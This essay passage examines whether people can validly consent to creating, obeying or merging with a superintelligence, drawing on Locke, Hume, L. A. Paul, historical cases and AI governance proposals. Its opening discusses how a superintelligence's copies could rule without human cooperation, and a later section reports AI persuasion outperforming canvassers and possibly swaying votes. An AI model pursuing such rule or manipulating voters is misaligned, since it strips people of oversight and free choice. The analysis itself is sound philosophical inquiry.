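Readers who commented on the essay raised two main objections. One was that intelligence can matter a great deal even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, since someone with an IQ of 70 would be unlikely to become president. The other was that an AI can copy itself and share its memories, so even a single system is a group. The second objection is more damaging to Patel's argument, because the copies might cooperate much more easily than human strangers do.

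Human rulers depend on soldiers, police officers and tax collectors, who can refuse to do their jobs. A superintelligence that needed people for this work would have to keep enough of them willing to do it. If its own copies could do the work, it could rule even if everyone stopped cooperating.

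## Whether humans can be asked to consent to a mind above their own

A superintelligence whose copies could do all its work would not need anyone's permission to rule in practice, but it might need permission to rule rightfully. If intelligence alone gives no right to rule, people's consent might give one. Consent is a familiar way for one person to gain authority over another. A recruit who enlists has to follow orders he could have ignored the day before, even if the sergeant is less intelligent than he is.

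### Three requests and what valid consent needs

Somebody could ask people for three quite different things:

- to let a developer create a mind far above the human level
- to accept that mind's authority, and with it a duty to do as it directs
- to have their own minds raised to a new level, for example by an implant or genetic engineering

A woman might want researchers to build a superintelligence that could cure her cancer, yet she might refuse to take orders from it. Her brother might want an implant that made him a genius and still oppose building the superintelligence.

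Consent changes what other people may do only if it is informed, competent and free. A patient gives valid consent to an operation if she knows the surgeon's plan and the main risks and alternatives, can weigh them, and agrees without threats or deceit. Hospitals can usually take two further conditions for granted. The matter must be hers to decide, since she can't agree to her neighbour's operation. She must also be free to change her mind until the surgeon starts, and in a medical trial she may leave at any point.

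| Condition | Creating the mind | Accepting its authority | Raising one's own mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Nobody can say what it would do | People could judge it over a trial period | Earlier users could describe some of the effects |
| Free | Nobody could opt out of the effects | Depends on whether people could manage without it | Depends on pressure from employers and rivals |
| The person's own to decide | No | Only for her own affairs | Mostly |
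| Open to a change of mind | Probably not | Only while people can still remove it | Depends on the method |

Most of the public argument is about creating the mind, which does worst on these tests.

### Agreeing to something nobody can imagine

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine that they could become vampires. Friends who have done it say life is now wonderful, but that no human could understand what it is like. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned in any other way and changes what she cares about. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

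People often make big decisions by imagining each outcome and choosing the one they would value most. Paul argues that this method fails for transformative experiences. A woman who has never had a child doesn't know what having one would be like for her, and the experience may change the values she would use to judge it.

Raising one's own intelligence would surely be transformative. Suppose a treatment would raise a woman's intelligence as far above its present level as that level is above a six-year-old's. If she asked 100 people who had taken it, 95 might say they were glad they had. But she would get the same answer about a drug that made people content with whatever had happened to them. She would also wonder whether she would still enjoy talking to her husband.

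Paul suggests that people can make such choices according to whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Valid consent doesn't require an accurate picture of the future. Couples decide to have children without knowing what it will be like, and few people think this makes their decision invalid. So an adult could probably give valid consent to raising her own intelligence, especially if she could do it in small steps and stop when she wanted.

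Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot consent to the creation of a superintelligence. He regards building one as an experiment on everyone alive. Research ethics requires the subjects of an experiment to give informed consent, but nobody can inform them about the effects of a system that no one can explain or predict.

The usual reply is that patients consent to surgery they don't understand, but no one has a record for superintelligence like the one surgeons have for common operations. A man who needs his appendix out may not know what an appendix does, but he knows why he needs the operation, and surgeons can tell him how often it goes wrong because they have done it millions of times.

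The first patient to have a new operation is a better example. In 1967 Louis Washkansky, who was dying of heart failure in Cape Town, agreed to receive the first human heart transplant. He lived for 18 days afterwards. The surgeon, Christiaan Barnard, had reportedly given him an 80% chance of success, which was far too optimistic. Even so, most people would accept that a dying man can agree to an untried operation, provided he knows it is untried.

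So people can consent to something unpredictable if they know that it is unpredictable and roughly how much they could lose. Yampolskiy is wrong if he thinks unpredictability alone rules out consent. But Washkansky was risking only the short time he had left. Someone who agreed to the creation of a superintelligence could put no limit on what might go wrong, and would be accepting the risk on behalf of people who had never met her.

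### Agreeing for good

People can validly consent to things that nobody can undo, though irreversibility is a reason for more care. A man can give his sister a kidney, for example, but hospitals make him talk to several people first and give him time to reconsider.

John Locke thought that nobody could consent to become a slave, because a person can't give away more power over his life than he has himself. Mill reached the same conclusion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society normally lets a man make his own bargains out of respect for his freedom, but a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all his future freedom in a single act.

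Suppose a man of 30 promises to obey a superintelligence for life, and at 50 he decides the promise was a mistake. If it still binds him, he lives under a power he can't check, however kind it is. If he may drop it whenever he likes, he has only been deferring to the superintelligence by choice.

Some arrangements fall in between. A recruit signs up for a fixed number of years, and an employee has to follow her manager's reasonable instructions until she resigns. People could likewise accept a superintelligence's authority over, say, air traffic for five years at a time. They would then have a real duty to obey, and it seems possible to consent to such a duty.

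Some legal theorists think a ruler can have authority without consent if it acts as a trustee, as a guardian does for an orphan who never chose him. Rost considers this the theory most favourable to rule by a superintelligence. But he points out that it too requires people to be able to judge the trustee's performance and end the arrangement.

### When 70 accept and 30 refuse

Imagine an island with 100 adults. Someone offers them an irreversible step, and 70 accept while 30 refuse.

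If the step is a treatment that raises the mind of whoever takes it, the islanders can proceed as in a medical trial. Researchers who hoped for 100 volunteers and got 70 may not enrol the other 30 just because most people were keen. The 30 might still suffer, because employers might stop hiring anyone who had refused. The next person to accept the treatment might then do it mainly to stay employable. Her consent would be less free, but nobody would have treated her without it.

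A superintelligence will exist for all of the islanders or for none, so they can't divide up its creation in this way. A better comparison is a new constitution, which binds even the people who voted against it.

The United States Constitution took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, or 69%, almost the same share as on the island. But it applied only to the states that ratified. Rhode Island rejected it in a 1788 referendum by about 2,700 votes to 237, though many of the Constitution's supporters boycotted the vote. A special convention in the state ratified it in 1790, by 34 votes to 32, after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off the state's trade. Enslaved people and nearly all women had no say on whether to ratify, although the Constitution governed them too.

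This history supports the 70, because if people now accept a constitution that began with threats and exclusions, it seems unreasonable to demand perfect consent for anything new. But Americans could change the Constitution afterwards. Opponents' complaints led to the first ten amendments within a few years, and later amendments abolished slavery and gave women the vote. The 30 islanders could not hope to reverse the step by winning a later vote, because nobody can reverse it. In 70 years nearly all of the original 100 would be dead, and their grandchildren could not undo the decision even if they all wanted to.

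Locke's theory favours the 30, though he is often cited in support of majority rule. He thought that each person must agree to join a political society, and that the majority may then bind its members because otherwise the society could never act. He argued that forming a society does not injure outsiders, since it leaves them as free as they were before. The 70 could not claim this about a superintelligence unless they could shield the 30 from its effects.

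Requiring everyone to agree would also be hard to accept, because one stubborn islander could then deny the other 99 a cure. A larger majority makes a decision fairer in one respect, since it disappoints fewer people. But if 99 accepted and one refused, he would still not have consented. The 99 would need some other justification for what they did to him, such as an emergency.

### Whether using AI products counts as agreement

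Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly users by June 2026. Most of them signed up voluntarily, so it might seem that people have already consented to a mind above their own.

Locke's theory of tacit consent is the natural basis for this argument. He had to explain why people should obey a government they had never promised to obey. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he answered that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly agrees to obey its laws while he does so. Owning land there, lodging for a week and travelling freely on the highway all count.

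In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He asked whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages is free to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man does not freely consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

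Even on Locke's view, using a chatbot would commit people to very little. A traveller on the highway agrees to obey the laws of the road, not to accept whatever the government may build next. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday has likewise agreed, at most, to the terms of that service. Samuel (2024), in *Objection 1*, also distinguishes using one AI system from supporting the larger project of building a general-purpose machine that surpasses people. She adds that few users know the real costs of these systems, and that many people use technology they dislike for fear of falling behind at work. She says she uses the social network X only because her job as a journalist seems to require it.

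Hume's objection is more damaging, because it also covers people who never use the products. A user who dislikes a chatbot can close her account, so she may well be consenting to it while she keeps the account. But closing the account would not protect her from a superintelligence. Like the man on the ship, she and a farmer who has never touched a computer would have nowhere else to go.

Buyers also can't accept a risk on behalf of their neighbours. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* describes a hypothetical fertiliser company in Toronto that announces its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. Strong sales of the compound would not show that North Americans had agreed to that risk.

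Hume thought that almost every government had begun in conquest or usurpation, but that people should still obey because society could not survive otherwise. If he was right, the lack of consent wouldn't settle whether a superintelligence could rightfully rule. Its defenders would have to show that society needed its rule, which is much harder than showing that many people use chatbots.

Another reply is that nobody voted on the printing press, electricity or the internet. Samuel answers that it would have been hard to consult large numbers of people before mass communication existed, and that those inventions didn't threaten to wipe out humanity or make it subservient to something else. She adds that governments and scientists did limit some technologies with very high stakes, citing the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed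 to restrict experiments that combined DNA from different organisms.

These examples show that societies can restrain a technology, but they are weaker evidence that the public consented. Diplomats negotiated the treaties, and Asilomar was mostly a meeting of scientists. The public has rarely had a direct say over dangerous inventions. This may mean consent is too much to ask, or that people in the past had a fair complaint.

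### Who may put the question

In February 1946, Commodore Ben Wyatt of the US Navy asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll in the Pacific whether they would leave their islands temporarily so that the United States could test atomic bombs. He told them it was for the good of mankind. Their leader, Juda, answered that they would go, believing that everything was in the hands of God. President Truman had already approved the tests. The islanders nearly starved on the atoll where the navy put them, and radiation has kept them from resettling Bikini permanently.

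The islanders said yes, but their answer fails every test of valid consent except competence. They didn't know what the bombs would do to their soil, and nobody had told them they might never return. They could hardly refuse a navy that had just won a war. Wyatt also had no right to present as a choice something his government had already decided.

An AI company that asked for consent today would have some of the same problems. It would already have spent billions of dollars on the project, and it would choose the wording and date of the question. It could ask "Do you want a cure for cancer?" or "Do you want a mind that nobody can switch off?" about the same machine. In a 2016 interview that Truthdig quotes, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governing board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why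 these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI has not created such a board.

Governments have a better claim to ask for consent, because voters can remove at least some of them. But no government can consent on behalf of another country's citizens, and many aren't accountable to their own. The United Nations represents nearly every state, including the dictatorships. Parents can consent to treatment for a child, but only for the child's benefit, and nobody can ask people who have not been born.

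Landemore thinks that the ideal would be citizens' assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading to a global one. Since there may be no time for this, she proposes three stages:

1. AI models would quickly ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it.
2. Smaller groups of people would discuss the results with each other online and revise them.
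3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would report to a global assembly that could change or replace the earlier text.

She wants AI companies to run the first stage because nobody else can reach so many people at once. Some have already consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide an AI model, and a model trained on them was in some respects less biased than the standard one. In 2022 Meta held online discussions about bullying in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries.

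Landemore admits that a text written this way would have limited legitimacy, because the people consulted might not be representative. She replies that most early democratic constitutions left out women, and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. This is a good reply for the text she has in mind, which people could revise and no court would enforce, but a poor one for a decision to create a superintelligence, because the people left out might never get a chance to correct it.

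### When the machine can influence the answer

Landemore also warns that AI models are not neutral about what they summarise. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that many models showed more extreme values than the average person.

A model that talks to voters could change their views as well as misreport them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people and elite competitive debaters. They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The AI changed people's opinions by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers did. It was also far better at getting people to donate real money to charity.

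If votes moved as much as opinions did in this experiment, replacing the canvassers with AI could turn a 47% to 53% defeat into a narrow victory. Votes would probably move less, because the participants had a single text conversation, while voters hear from both sides for months. But in a referendum on superintelligence, one side might have better AI than the other.

Persuasion doesn't always make consent invalid. A doctor who talks a frightened patient into an operation by explaining the facts has helped her decide. The participants in Hackenburg's study rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. These included giving information about the issue and showing what a donation would achieve, but also stirring emotions and making people expect to regret saying no. In earlier experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and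 other colleagues found that methods which made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

People might be unable to tell whether a superintelligence was explaining something to them or manipulating them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) objects to calling its guidance "advice" if people can't understand the basis for it. He points out that it could perhaps have argued just as convincingly for the opposite decision. If so, a vote of 90% in favour would be little evidence of what people wanted, since the machine's persuasiveness could explain it.

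The obvious precaution is to hold the vote before anyone builds the machine, so that it can't influence the voters. But they would then know much less about what they were voting on than if they waited to see how it behaved. They could reduce this problem by testing weaker systems first and keeping those systems out of the campaign, but the evidence might not apply to a much stronger one.

### What the public has said so far

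In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complained that companies were pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

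The early signatories had little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who made modern AI possible. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates, and Rost reported over 133,000 in 2026.

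The statement would reverse the present default, under which companies may build what they like unless someone stops them. But "buy-in" is weaker than consent and hard to measure. The signatories don't say whether 51% would be enough, or whether Americans could decide for Indonesians. A person who still objected after both conditions were met would be in the same position as the 30 islanders. The statement also concerns only whether to create the machine, so public support for building it would not be agreement to obey it.

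In the best-known survey figures, only 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it had been proven safe, according to a reader's comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* attributes the figures to the institute itself, which campaigns for a ban. Answers to such questions also depend a lot on the wording, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 5% and 64%.

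Truthdig argues that if the public could vote on building ever more powerful AI, it would probably end the project. The article cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. It also cites figures from the jobs site Glassdoor, where the share of employees with a favourable view of AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%. These surveys asked about AI at work and in daily life, and someone can dislike AI-written emails but still want a machine that cures dementia. The results show that the companies can't claim the public's consent, but they don't show how people would vote after a serious debate.

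Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argues mainly that nobody could control a superintelligence. He compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. He wants governments to cap the computing power that goes into AI systems and to encourage narrower tools instead. Some writers have treated his essay as an argument about consent. Rost lists it under the subtitle "ASI [artificial superintelligence] without humanity's consent is theft", but the essay's actual subtitle doesn't mention consent or theft.

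Consent appears in his essay mostly as a condition for changing course later. He allows that people might one day decide to let machines run the world, but only after "meaningful global inclusive discussion" and with a much better scientific understanding of them. Unlike Yampolskiy, he thinks humanity could make this choice properly. But if he is right about the fern, humanity would have to get it right the first time.

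During 2026 more people asked for a public say in AI. After a February AI summit in Delhi, Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* called for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity. Rost reports that the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence. In July more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act quickly. Landemore noticed that their statement mentioned society only as a beneficiary. No country had held a vote on whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

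### The case against waiting for approval

Refusal can also harm people, because about 60 million die each year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might be able to cure. In a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compared building one to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He argued that people now alive might reasonably accept quite a high risk of catastrophe, since they will all die without a breakthrough of this kind.

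Suppose that 10 of the 100 islanders have a disease that will kill them within ten years. Only a superintelligence could cure it, but there is a 5% chance that it would kill everybody instead. Building it now would lead to five deaths on average, compared with ten if it is never built. The 30 who refuse may be right, but their choice would also do harm.

The islanders could also wait. If five years of safety research would reduce the risk to 1%, five of the patients would die in the meantime, and the remaining risk would add about one more death on average. That makes six deaths, slightly more than if they built now. But if the risk today were 20%, which Truthdig gives as Elon Musk's estimate for the real world, an average of 20 people would die if they built now, and still six if they waited. So the argument for hurrying depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

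Even a favourable average would not amount to consent. If three of the patients are among the 30 who refused, the other 27 are healthy and would risk death for the sake of others. Doctors may not put them in a trial on those terms, however good the expected results. Bostrom's comparison has the same gap, because surgeons need each patient's agreement and can't operate on a whole ward just because most of the patients said yes.

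The 70 might answer that refusing also forces an outcome on people who didn't choose it. If the 30 get their way, seven patients who wanted to take the risk must keep the disease. This complaint would be decisive if those seven could try the cure without endangering anyone else, but they can't, so they are asking the healthy islanders to risk their lives for them. Most people think we may not endanger someone's life without permission in order to save another person, unless the risk is very small or the number saved is very large.

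Aguirre accepts that waiting for cures would be "a real cost", but thinks researchers with good AI tools could find many of them without a superintelligence. He adds that people could build one later, and almost everyone would still get the benefits. The exceptions would be those who died in the meantime. Whether they could fairly complain depends partly on how much sooner a superintelligence would have found a cure than the tools did.

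The most practical objection to waiting is that someone else might not wait. If Americans refused and a Chinese company went ahead, or the other way round, the refusal would only have changed who built the machine. Aguirre replies that governments could enforce an agreement because a few companies make the specialised chips these systems need. That would be easier to arrange now than after better software had reduced the number of chips required. If no agreement is possible, a government might be justified in building a superintelligence in self-defence, but it would be acting without the consent of its citizens or anyone else.
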